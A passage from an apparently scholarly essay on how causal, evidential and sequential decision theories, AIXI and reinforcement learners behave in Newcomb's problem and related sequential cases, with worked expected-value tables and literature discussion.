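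Heinisch assumes that her agent could not foresee this. A formula that values each action by its best possible continuation recommends "A", because AA is still available. Lewis's formula recommends "B" if the agent knows how its second choice will depend on its first, since that dependence is part of a dependency hypothesis. The comparison with Lewis therefore holds when an agent chooses a whole policy and will carry it out, but it can fail for a single action if the agent will later depart from the policy. In Mennen's proposal, the utility function never changes, and if it is also continuous, choosing step by step leads to an optimal policy.

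Ordinary AIXI's programs take actions as inputs, whereas joint AIXI's hypotheses generate actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter classify joint AIXI as a kind of evidential decision theorist. Some people argue that AIXI reasons evidentially because its hypotheses generate actions as well as percepts, but this applies to joint AIXI and not to ordinary AIXI.

A better objection to calling AIXI a causal decision theorist is that its programs need not respect causation as we understand it. The only restriction is that no percept may depend on a later action. If the agent sees the content of Newcomb's opaque box only after choosing, a program can use that choice to determine what the box contains. In such a program, the agent controls the content of the box just as it controls a robot arm. If most of the weight is on programs like this, maximising expected utility with fixed weights leads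 the agent to take one box.

Lewis's formula gives the same recommendation to anyone who believes that the box's content depends causally on the choice. Two-boxers would say this belief is false, because the predictor filled the box earlier. AIXI is therefore a causal decision theorist in the sense that it evaluates actions by the dependencies in its programs, without treating the next action as evidence about which program is correct. But this does not determine how many boxes it will take.

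## What does the agent do in Newcomb's problem when its causal model is given?

If an agent already knows how Newcomb's predictor works, we can calculate what each decision theory recommends. Everitt and colleagues did this for a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time, and Leike and Everitt published a program that computes the values.

### A single choice

The hidden state is "full" or "empty", and each has a prior probability of 1/2. In the model, an agent takes only the opaque box with probability 0.99 if that box is full and with probability 0.01 if it is empty. By Bayes' rule,

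$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one box})=\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.01}=0.99$$

and, in the same way, $P(\text{full}\mid\text{both boxes})=0.01$. An agent that follows EDT uses these two probabilities, while an agent that follows CDT uses 1/2 for either choice. The expected values in dollars are:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $0.99\times1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$ | $0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$ |
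| CDT | $0.5\times1{,}000{,}000=500{,}000$ | $0.5\times1{,}000+0.5\times1{,}001{,}000=501{,}000$ |

The paper's appendix mistakenly lists the last value as 500,500, but the program gives 501,000. Sequence utility gives the same values as CDT if the agent considers two equally long world programs, one with a full box and one with an empty box.

Under CDT, taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more than taking one in each hidden state, so its advantage doesn't depend on the prior. Decision theorists say that taking both dominates taking one.

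EDT's recommendation does depend on the predictor's accuracy, $p$. With even prior odds, an agent that follows EDT takes one box if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p\;>\;1{,}000\,p+1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p>0.5005$. At an accuracy of exactly 50.05%, both choices are worth $500,500. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the general threshold, $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

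Lewis used the low threshold to argue that Newcomb's problem is common. Suppose two prisoners can each take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other declines the thousand. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each does better by taking the thousand, but both do better if neither takes it than if both do. Each prisoner's choice can also be used to predict the other's, and the prisoners need to be only slightly alike for that prediction to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

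Some philosophers say that if the predictor is perfect, the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theorist's reply that an agent who took one box and got the million would still have done better by taking both.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers the taunt in his title by saying that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because the predictor had reserved the money for irrational people. He calls one-boxers "pre-rewarded" because their choice doesn't cause the reward. Everitt and colleagues disagree. They judge an agent by whether it gets the most utility, and in Newcomb's problem one-boxers do.

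In one version of the argument for one-boxing, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that "expected return" means evidential expected value, so the argument assumes its conclusion. He thinks it works better as an inference to the best explanation of why one-boxers are richer, namely that they choose well.

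Wells then offers a rival explanation, using a case similar to the business class passengers but closer to Newcomb's. An observer puts a million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for everyone else, so blue-eyed people who take one box get richer than green-eyed people who take both. If Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers may be rich for a similar reason, because they tend to have the brain the predictor rewards. An evidential theorist can reply that people know their own eye colour, so they learn nothing new about the box from their choice, and EDT also recommends taking both in the eye-colour case. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the scan showed until it chooses.

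Lewis concedes that the argument ends in a standoff. He had hoped to show that a predictor could enrich irrational agents whichever theory of rationality was right. But suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. Once the agent believes the announcement, that choice is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The case is contradictory because EDT would have to both condemn and recommend the same choice, and one-boxers can consistently deny that irrational agents ever foreseeably get rich.

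A blog post called *Poor one-boxers* describes a case close to the one Lewis couldn't construct. The agent cares only about the money it can spend today. Each day it faces a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in the transparent box and $100 or nothing in the opaque one. Before each problem, it receives a pension of $1,000 if it took both boxes the day before, or $100 if it took only the opaque one. On most days, an EDT agent has $200 to spend and a CDT agent has $1,010. Mocking the one-boxers would be unfair, since neither agent chooses with the next day's pension in mind. The post argues that mocking two-boxers in the original problem is unfair for a similar reason.

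In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz traces the dispute to which agents each side compares. One-boxers do better among people who have the same information when choosing, but two-boxers do better by exactly $1,000 among people whose opaque boxes have the same content. Schwarz prefers the second comparison but admits that he can't justify it without assuming his own view, and he thinks his opponents are in the same position. This seems right to me, so we can't use the wealth of one-boxers to decide between the theories.

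A few causal theorists reject two-boxing. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theory can justify taking one box if the agent's model also represents how its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions.

### A contract that fines two-boxing

Both sides agree that an agent who could influence the prediction should try to be someone who takes one box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, on the causal view it may be rational to develop a disposition to take one box even though the act itself is irrational.

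Everitt and colleagues turn Newcomb's problem into a sequential problem. At step 1, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. At step 2, it chooses between taking one box and taking both. In their model, the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent signs. After signing, the agent gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $999,000 for taking both, so even an agent that follows CDT takes one.

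The table gives the value of each policy, again with a 1% error rate. SPEDT is like SAEDT but conditions on the agent's whole future policy.

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | **700,000** |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | **990,000** | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

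The evidential agents refuse because they will take one box anyway, so the contract would cost them $300,000 and gain them nothing they don't already expect to get. An SCDT agent signs because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. It would pay up to $499,000 for the contract.

That limit depends on the even prior. An agent that knows it will take both boxes without the contract should expect the opaque box to be empty with probability 0.99 if it refuses. Refusing is then worth $11,000, and the agent should be willing to pay up to $989,000.

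If the predictor has already made its prediction, an SCDT agent refuses to sign. Everitt and colleagues state this without calculating it. If the agent signs now, the box is still full with probability 1/2, so signing and taking one box is worth $500,000-300,000=200{,}000$ dollars, compared with 501,000 for refusing and taking both. The agent would refuse even a free contract, because signing would lose it the extra 1,000 dollars.

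Everitt and colleagues consider refusing the contract and taking one box the winning policy, so by their standard SCDT loses about $290,000 compared with the evidential agents. A causal theorist can answer that the contract's price is reasonable for an opportunity that the evidential agents get for free.

### Looking into the box first

In their second variation, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, at no cost.

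| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | **501,000** |
| Look, take one if full and both if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take both if full and one if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, take one box | **990,000** | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | **501,000** |

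An SCDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it first looks inside the opaque one, so it is indifferent to looking. The evidential agents refuse to look, because once an agent knows what is in the opaque box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and EDT also recommends taking both.

The agent refuses to look for different reasons under SAEDT and SPEDT. Under SAEDT, looking isn't evidence about the hidden state, because it is equally likely in either one. The agent expects to find the box full half the time and to take both boxes either way, which is worth $501,000. Under SPEDT, the plan to take both boxes after looking is evidence that the box is empty, so the same policy is worth only $11,000. Looking and then taking one box is worth $990,000 under SPEDT, but the agent would abandon that plan after looking. The table therefore marks only policies that the agent would carry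 out.

Everitt and colleagues say the winning behaviour is to be indifferent to looking and take one box. None of the three theories recommends this. Refusing to look is free in their version, but Wells's version charges a fee. With a predictor that is 90% reliable, he calculates that an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing the content. Like SPEDT, he compares the expected payoff of taking one box unseen ($900,000) with that of taking both boxes after looking ($101,000). With the 99% predictor, the limit would be $979,000 under SPEDT and $489,000 under SAEDT.

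Paying so much to avoid free information looks foolish, but Wells doesn't use it as an argument against EDT, because evidential agents are still richer on average than causal agents after paying a small fee. People who look and take one box anyway do even better. Wells calls their behaviour insane, because some of them will see that the box is empty and take it alone. But Schwarz reports that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class came to agree that their reasoning also supports taking one box when both are transparent. Their argument relies on the value of committing to one box, which is not the reason EDT gives.

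Wells also describes a case where everyone gets the same opportunities and evidential agents end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying brings no benefit. A predictor who knows what the box contains has set a light, which is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expected the agent to take it for free, and off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expected the agent to pay. For the other two combinations, the light is on or off at random. The agent can look at the light, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

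With a perfect predictor, the evidential values after looking are:

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

An EDT agent would pay for the box whatever the light showed, at an average loss of $2,000. It foresees this and pays the fee instead, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents face the same odds on the coin toss, so the evidential theorist can't blame the difference on unequal opportunities. Schwarz's question about which agents to compare still applies, since after seeing the light each agent has information that isn't reflected in the overall average.

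The timing of the payment can also matter. In a version that Everitt and colleagues don't consider, the agent chooses at step 1 but opens the box only at step 2, after an action that makes no difference. By step 2, SCDT treats the first choice as evidence about the box, just as it treated petting the kitten as evidence about the parasite when the symptoms came late. One box is then worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000, so an SCDT agent takes one. An agent with sequence utility and the two equally long programs still values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000, so it takes both.

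### Endless rounds

In the sequential versions so far, the agent chooses between the boxes only once. Suppose instead that it faces the boxes in every round, forever. The calculations below are new and do not come from the literature. If the predictor simply copies the agent's previous action, the world program is short:

```
box = 0
loop forever:  read action
               print box, plus 1,000 if action is "both"
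               if action is "one", box = 1,000,000; otherwise box = 0
```

Let $x_t$ be 1 if the agent takes one box in round $t$ and 0 if it takes both, and let $x_0=0$, since the first box is empty. Each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The utility of an action sequence is

$$U=\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(1{,}000{,}000\,x_{t-1}+1{,}000\,(1-x_t)\Big)$$

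Each choice appears twice in this sum, once as a thousand dollars given up now and once as a million dollars gained in the next round. Collecting the terms for each choice gives

$$U=\frac{1{,}000}{1-\gamma}+\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1{,}000{,}000\,\gamma-1{,}000\big)\,x_t$$

The expression in brackets is positive if $\gamma>0.001$, so a causal agent takes one box in every round if it values the next round at more than a thousandth of the present one. With $\gamma=0.9$, always taking one box is worth $9,000,000 and always taking both is worth $10,000. Utility is bounded and continuous here, so choosing step by step leads to the best sequence. An evidential agent that remembers its last action makes the same choices, since it already knows what is in the box. The sequence here is endless, but with a fixed number of rounds either agent would take both boxes in the last one.

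*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* uses game theory to reach a similar conclusion, recommending that the agent take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both if it occurs only once. It suggests that each answer seems plausible because Nozick's story doesn't make clear which case he meant. But repetition gives a causal agent a reason to take one box only if its choices can affect later predictions.

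Now suppose the predictor reads the agent's program before the first round, works out what the agent will always do, and fills all the boxes or none. No action can change the contents, so the agent no longer has a causal reason to take only one box. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both in round $t$ adds $1{,}000\,\gamma^{t-1}$ to utility, so a causal agent takes both in every round. The first payment also reveals whether the boxes are full, so after that SCDT's past actions give no further evidence about the contents.

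The table gives the values for $\gamma=0.9$. In the second and third rows, the prior probability that the boxes are full is 1/2 and the predictor is 99% accurate.

| Predictor | Always one box | Always both |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the last action | 9,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Reads the program in advance, causal values | 5,000,000 | 5,010,000 |
| Reads the program in advance, evidential values given the policy | 9,900,000 | 110,000 |

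The values in the last two rows are ten times those of the single choice because the discounted rounds add up to ten full ones. If the predictor is right, the causal agent's opaque boxes are all empty and its discounted total is $10,000.

Suppose the predictor reads the program again before each round and runs it on the history so far. One possible policy is "take one box until you have taken both, then always take both". If an agent with this policy took both boxes once, it would take both in every later round, and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty each time. If $\gamma>0.001$, the agent therefore has a causal reason to keep taking one box. But always taking both is also stable, because an agent that will take both later whatever it does now gains nothing by taking one. If we extend SCDT's rule to an endless life, it permits either policy. If there is a known last round, it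 permits only always taking both. The agent will take both in the last round whatever has happened, so its choice in the round before can't affect the last prediction, and the same reasoning works back to the first round.

In all these cases, the predictor settles the content of a box before the agent chooses, so timing can't be what makes the problem hard. Lewis had already pointed out that the prediction could even come after the choice, as long as the choice doesn't influence it. In infinite sequences, the agent's actions are still correlated with predictions that none of those actions affect. If the predictions depend only on a program fixed before the first action, causal and evidential agents disagree in every round, however many rounds there are.

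## What does the agent do when it must learn how the predictor works?

So far the agent has known how the predictor works. An agent that starts with only a weighted list of world programs must infer this from its percepts, and its conclusions can lead it to take one box.

### Programs that read the choice

Since the agent opens the opaque box only after choosing, a world program can either compute the content from the choice or settle it beforehand:

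```
Responsive:  read action
             if action is "one", print 1,000,000; otherwise print 1,000

Preset:      box = 1,000,000 (in another version, box = 0)
             read action
             print box, plus 1,000 if action is "both"
```

The preset program seems to match Newcomb's story better, because the predictor fills the box before the choice. But the responsive program returns exactly the percepts that a perfect predictor would produce.

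The calculations in this part of the section are new. Let $w$ be the total weight of the responsive programs, $f$ the weight of preset programs with a full box, and $1-w-f$ the weight of preset programs with an empty one. The expected values in dollars are

$$\begin{aligned}EU(\text{one})&=1{,}000{,}000\,(w+f)\\EU(\text{both})&=1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,f\end{aligned}$$

and the difference is $1{,}000{,}000\,w-1{,}000$. Taking one box is better whenever $w$ exceeds 0.001. The weight $f$ cancels out, so it doesn't matter how likely the agent thinks it is that a preset box is full. If the responsive programs describe a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises only to about 0.00102.

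A weight of 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits of program length. If there is only one program of each type, the agent takes one box when the responsive program is at most nine bits longer than the preset one. An agent can therefore be more than 99% sure that the content was settled in advance and still take one box.

### How the weights change over many rounds

Suppose the agent plays many rounds, the predictor is always right, and neither type of program lets a choice affect later boxes. The responsive programs predict every percept correctly, so they keep all their weight. A preset program keeps its weight only if its stored contents match the agent's choices. If the preset programs give equal weight to every possible list of contents, each round halves their remaining weight. The table shows $w$ for responsive programs that start 30 bits behind.

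| Rounds played | Weight of responsive programs, $w$ | Better choice in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 | both |
| 20 | 0.00098 | both |
| 21 | 0.0019 | one |
| 30 | 0.5 | one |
| 40 | 0.999 | one |

Occasional mistakes by the predictor slow this down only slightly. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a responsive program has to store the mistakes, which takes about 0.08 bits per round, so it gains 0.92 bits per round on the preset lists instead of one.

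This works only if the agent's choices vary without a simple pattern. If the agent always takes both boxes, it always finds the opaque box empty. The very short preset program "always empty" then fits the evidence as well as the responsive program does, so $w$ stops rising. This is the familiar problem of learning about actions the agent doesn't take.

It may still decide to run a test. Suppose the only candidates are the responsive program and "always empty", and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Taking one box once costs $1,000 if the box is always empty. If the box is responsive, the agent gains $999,000 in that round and every later one. The test is worthwhile if

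$$\frac{w}{1-w}>\frac{1-\gamma}{999}$$

A weight of about 0.0001 is enough when $\gamma=0.9$, and about 0.000001 when $\gamma=0.999$. A patient agent will therefore try one box at a much lower weight than it would need if it considered only the immediate payoff.

A preset program can match an arbitrary run of choices only if it contains those choices or a procedure that produces them. The general solution is for the program to contain a copy of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant similarly describe Newcomb-like problems as cases where the world contains several pieces shaped approximately like the agent. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines environments that explicitly run a copy of the agent. One of them reruns the agent at every step on a history in which all the rewards are 0, then gives a reward of 1 if the agent would have acted the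 same way and −1 otherwise. It can do this because it takes the agent's policy as an input. A world program in the expected utility formula receives only actions, so it would have to include the policy in its own code.

Suppose a copy of the agent takes 1,000 bits. A preset program that contains such a copy starts with far less weight than the responsive program. As long as the agent follows its policy, both programs predict the same percepts, so evidence doesn't change their relative weights. The agent ends up almost certain that its choice fills the box. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent in advance, this belief is false, but it earns the agent a million dollars a round. The error would show only if the agent made a choice that its copy didn't make, for example by tossing a coin the predictor couldn't foresee. No program can contain an exact copy of AIXI, so a preset program for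 AIXI's predictor would need an approximation or a shortcut that happens to give the right answers.

### When the agent sees the content first

If both boxes are transparent, the content of the second box is a percept that comes before the action. A program must print it without having read the choice, which rules out responsive programs. Once the agent has seen a million dollars, the money is there under every remaining program, whichever action comes next. *On Functional Decision Theory* uses this version of the problem and notes that an agent who took both boxes would get a million and a thousand. An agent with sequence utility reaches the same result however many rounds it has played, provided its choice doesn't affect later rounds.

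Programs that stop printing are a possible exception. A program could print a full box, wait for the action, and then compute forever without printing again if the agent takes both. In AIXI's formula, a program that has stopped printing contributes no further reward. If such programs have a share $v$ of the remaining weight, one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $(1-v)\times1{,}001{,}000$ dollars, so the agent takes one box if $v$ is more than about 0.001. In a single round, equally short programs that stop printing after "one" cancel this effect. But if the agent has already played many rounds in which its choice matched the box's content, those rounds eliminate programs that stop after a match and leave the ones that stop after a mismatch. For sequence utility, the outcome would depend on the score that $U$ gives to a world that has stopped printing.

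### The argument about AIXI

People have argued at length online about whether AIXI would take one box or both.

Those who expect AIXI to take both boxes imagine that it first watches the predictor play with 1,000 other agents. The predictor fills each box in advance and is right every time, while AIXI's own boxes sit untouched in view. AIXI should conclude that its opaque box is already either full or empty, and that taking both is better in either case. The predictor can foresee this by following the same short argument, without computing AIXI's formula, and leave the box empty. AIXI can work this out too, so it expects an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. On this view, AIXI's design is at fault because none of its programs can represent the formula that defines AIXI as a common cause of the prediction and its own action.

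Their opponents reply that AIXI's behaviour depends on its history and on the language that sets its prior. Nothing in the formula requires a program to respect our idea of physics. If the evidence has convinced AIXI that the content of the box correlates with its choice, then programs with that correlation must already have most of the weight. With different experience, it could come to act according to causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or something else. One of them describes an AIXI that lives in a house and only sometimes wants the million dollars, because the money might attract burglars. Its choices therefore vary, the predictor keeps predicting them correctly, and the programs in which the box's content responds to the choice come to outweigh the others.

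One argument for this second view confuses ordinary AIXI with joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate the actions too.

Watching other agents doesn't change $w$, because their choices reach AIXI as percepts, which responsive and preset programs can explain in the same way. The programs differ only about AIXI's own box. A responsive program needs an extra clause saying that this box depends on AIXI's action. If the clause takes ten bits or more, $w$ is below the threshold of 0.001 and AIXI takes both boxes, so the two sides are assuming different lengths for the clause. The clause has to pick out one action and one box in a detailed model of the world, which probably takes more than ten bits, so I think the first view is right about a single choice after watching others.

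The second view is right about an AIXI that has played many varied rounds itself. Its opponents are correct that rounds in which AIXI doesn't want the million aren't Newcomb's problem, but the evidence from them still counts in later rounds when it does. They are also correct that a responsive program would have to recognise each new Newcomb round and pick out the relevant action, but this lengthens the program only by a fixed amount, which enough rounds can make up for.

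### Learning the value of each action

Most practical learning systems don't weigh world programs. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a common method is to estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem. The algorithms ended up taking one box, which is usually called the maximum expected utility solution.

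Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, reached a different result with a different predictor. Their predictor responds to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses, and can't foresee which action the agent will draw. If the agent takes one box with probability $x$, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $x$. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent one is worth 5, so the expected rewards are

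$$q(\text{one})=10x,\qquad q(\text{both})=10x+5$$

Under any policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more reward than taking one. But if the policy takes one box with probability $x$, its average reward is $x\cdot10x+(1-x)(10x+5)=5+5x$, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this type settles on a policy, the policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. The reason is that if some other action were better under the final policy, the learner's accurate estimates would show this, and it would move away from that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the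 only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

For example, a learner that nearly always takes one box occasionally takes both as an experiment. The predictor has filled the box because of the learner's usual policy, so the experiment yields 15 instead of 10. The learner concludes that taking both is better, but if it adopts this as its policy, it gets 5.

The results differ because of what the predictor can foresee. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. Its experiments then don't mislead it, because the predictor usually foresees them too. This corresponds to a world where the responsive program is right about every choice, including the random ones. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, since an AI can choose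 almost at random while someone with its source code can still work out the probabilities.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle on an action. By my calculation, a learner that values each action at its average past reward and experiments less and less often can go on taking one box most of the time without ever settling. Each experiment with both boxes earns about 15 and pushes the average for "both" above 10. The learner then switches to taking both, gets 5, and switches back when the average falls below 10 again. About one reward of 5 for each reward of 15 keeps the average near 10. As experiments become rarer, so do the rounds in which the learner takes both. But if the same learner starts out taking both, its experiments with one box earn nothing, and it stays with both.

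Bell and colleagues prove that in some problems, learners can't settle on a policy. In their example with three actions, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time, but a learner close to that policy moves away from it. They also tested learners on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The learners kept drifting between the three moves, though Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that this continues forever.

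If the learner does not keep experimenting forever, only a weaker condition applies. All the actions it still takes must have equal value, but actions it has given up may be better. It can therefore take one box forever.

Another approach is to assign values to whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies of such learners usually found that they converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that scores policies in this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility, and it ranks policies by their worst-case expected value. In their test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent takes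 one box with probability $x$ and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, the expected reward is

$$10\big(x(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big)+(1-x)$$

Raising $x$ increases this if $10(2\alpha-1)>1$, or $\alpha>0.55$. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both below it.

Aryal and colleagues present this as the right choice for the right reason, in contrast to evidential decision theory. But their formula gives the same values as conditioning on the policy, so this problem can't distinguish the two. As they acknowledge, the agent has nothing to learn in this problem. It knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the worst-case rule seems to have no effect. Their result shows what happens when an agent compares policies, but not how such an agent would discover that a predictor is responding to its policy.

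### Who calculates the reward

A learner's choices also depend on where its rewards come from. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer. The overseer scores each action by estimating how much utility it has produced. The agent and the overseer can each calculate expected values causally or evidentially, so a single system can contain two decision theories.

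Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the box is as likely to be full as empty. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, its score equals that amount, whichever decision theory the overseer follows. The agent then has to predict how much it will receive, and the agent's own decision theory determines how it makes that prediction. If the overseer sees only the action, the overseer has to estimate the amount, and the agent only needs to know which action gets the higher score.

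| What the overseer sees | Whose theory decides | Evidential values (one box, both) | Causal values (one box, both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | the agent's | 900,000 and 101,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |
| Only the action | the overseer's | 900,000 and 101,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |

A causal agent therefore takes one box if its overseer is evidential and sees only the action. The agent's choice causes the score, so the agent doesn't have to believe that its choice affects the content of the box. If the agent learns world programs, a responsive program would then correctly describe its rewards.

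Oesterheld proves this for causal and evidential decision theory in general. When the overseer sees only the action, any other information it uses in scoring is independent of the action, so the expected reward is the same whether the agent conditions on the action or intervenes on it. That is, $E[R\mid a]=E[R\mid do(a)]$, where $R$ is the reward. When the overseer's observations already determine its estimate of utility, learning the action doesn't change that estimate, so its causal and evidential calculations of the reward agree.

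A designer who wants the overseer's theory to determine the agent's choices should therefore have the overseer give the score before seeing any results. The score will then be less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the action and partial evidence of the results, the designer has to give both the overseer and the agent the intended theory. Oesterheld's proofs cover a single decision by an agent that already has a model of its world and a known decision theory. He leaves open which theory, if any, describes the behaviour of actual reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether his results extend to sequences of decisions.

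## Which other objections to causal decision theory carry over to sequences of choices?

Causal theorists can excuse two-boxers for ending up poor by saying that the predictor never offered them a million. This excuse doesn't work if a causal agent pays for something it could have declined for free. Critics have constructed such cases, as well as cases in which a causal agent can't settle on any choice. An agent with sequence utility avoids some of these problems, but in several cases it ends up with less money than the causal agent.

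### A guaranteed loss over two choices

Arif Ahmed argues that a causal agent can accept a guaranteed loss when it has to choose more than once. Spencer gives a version of Ahmed's case in *An argument against causal decision theory*. A transparent box contains \$10. An opaque box contains \$50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of \$50 if the predictor expected it to take both. After taking the opaque box or both boxes, but before looking inside the opaque one, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins \$25 or loses \$75. Betting "wrong" wins \$75 or loses \$25.

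| Plan | Opaque box contains \$50 | Opaque box contains the debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 75 | −125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −15 | −15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 135 | −65 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent starts out thinking that the \$50 and the debt are equally likely. Whichever option it takes, it will then be 90% sure that the predictor was right, so it will bet "right". A causal agent foresees this bet. With that bet, taking both boxes loses \$15 for certain, while taking one has an expected value of $0.5\times75+0.5\times(-125)=-25$ dollars, because CDT doesn't count the choice as evidence about the box's contents. The agent takes both boxes and loses \$15, although taking one box and betting "wrong" would have guaranteed it a gain of \$25.

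Ahmed's argument relies on the principle that agents shouldn't make a series of choices if they know beforehand that another available series would leave them better off. The usual argument for two-boxing applies the same idea to a single act, so Ahmed thinks causal theorists can't easily reject it for a series of acts. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) attributes the loss to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, which hides or discounts evidence that an observer would use and that the agents themselves use once they have acted.

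EDT also violates the principle. It recommends taking one box and betting "right", which it values at \$55, although taking both and betting "wrong" pays \$60 more in either column. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Ahmed accepts this. Ahmed aims to show that "you could have done better" is no argument for CDT over EDT. Still, only the causal agent is certain to lose money here.

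Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that, under the principle for single acts, an agent should make the most of its present situation. At the first step, the agent doesn't control its later bet, so it should treat its later self like another person. Two prisoners who both defect know they would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Spencer also defends the causal agent in this case, and shows that its two choices form a prisoners' dilemma. Taking both boxes looks better at the start whichever bet follows, and "right" looks better at the time of the bet whichever boxes the agent took. Yet on both occasions the agent would prefer the certain \$25 to the certain loss.

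This explains how the loss comes about, but I don't think it removes the puzzle. Prisoners have different interests, whereas this agent wants the same money throughout and learns nothing except what it has just done. Schwarz concedes that one might expect plans and choices to agree under these conditions. His preferred version of CDT avoids the loss in another way, by considering only decisions that would still look best once the agent had made them and choosing the most valuable of these. An agent that has decided on one box is 90% sure of the \$50, so it values one box at \$55 and both at −\$15. An agent that has decided on both is 90% sure of the debt, so it values both at −\$15 and one box at −\$105. Each decision still looks best once made, so Schwarz's rule selects one box, which has the higher value.

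Neal questions whether the case could arise without a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts. An agent that compares whole plans may keep changing its mind until time runs out, so that its final choice is close to random. It would then have little reason to believe the predictor foresaw the choice. Betting "right" pays only if the predictor is correct more than 75% of the time.

The certain loss requires an agent that ignores the evidence from an action before acting and uses it afterwards. SCDT, as Everitt and colleagues define it, avoids the loss because the money arrives only after the bet, when the first choice already counts as evidence. An agent with sequence utility avoids the loss because it never treats the choice as evidence. With two equally weighted programs, one containing the \$50 and the other the debt, this agent takes both boxes and bets "wrong".

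| Agent | Plan | Its own estimate | Average result if the predictor is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, updating after it acts | both, "right" | −15 | −15 |
| SCDT | one, "right" | 55 | 55 |
| EDT | one, "right" | 55 | 55 |
| Sequence utility, two programs | both, "wrong" | 35 | −45 |

Ahmed's objection doesn't carry over, because a plan that does worse than another in every program has lower expected utility, so an agent with fixed weights never adopts it. But this agent is consistent only because, after taking both boxes, it still assigns the debt a probability of one half, which leads it to bet against a predictor who is usually right. On average it loses three times as much as the agent in Ahmed's objection.

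### A seller who predicts the buyer

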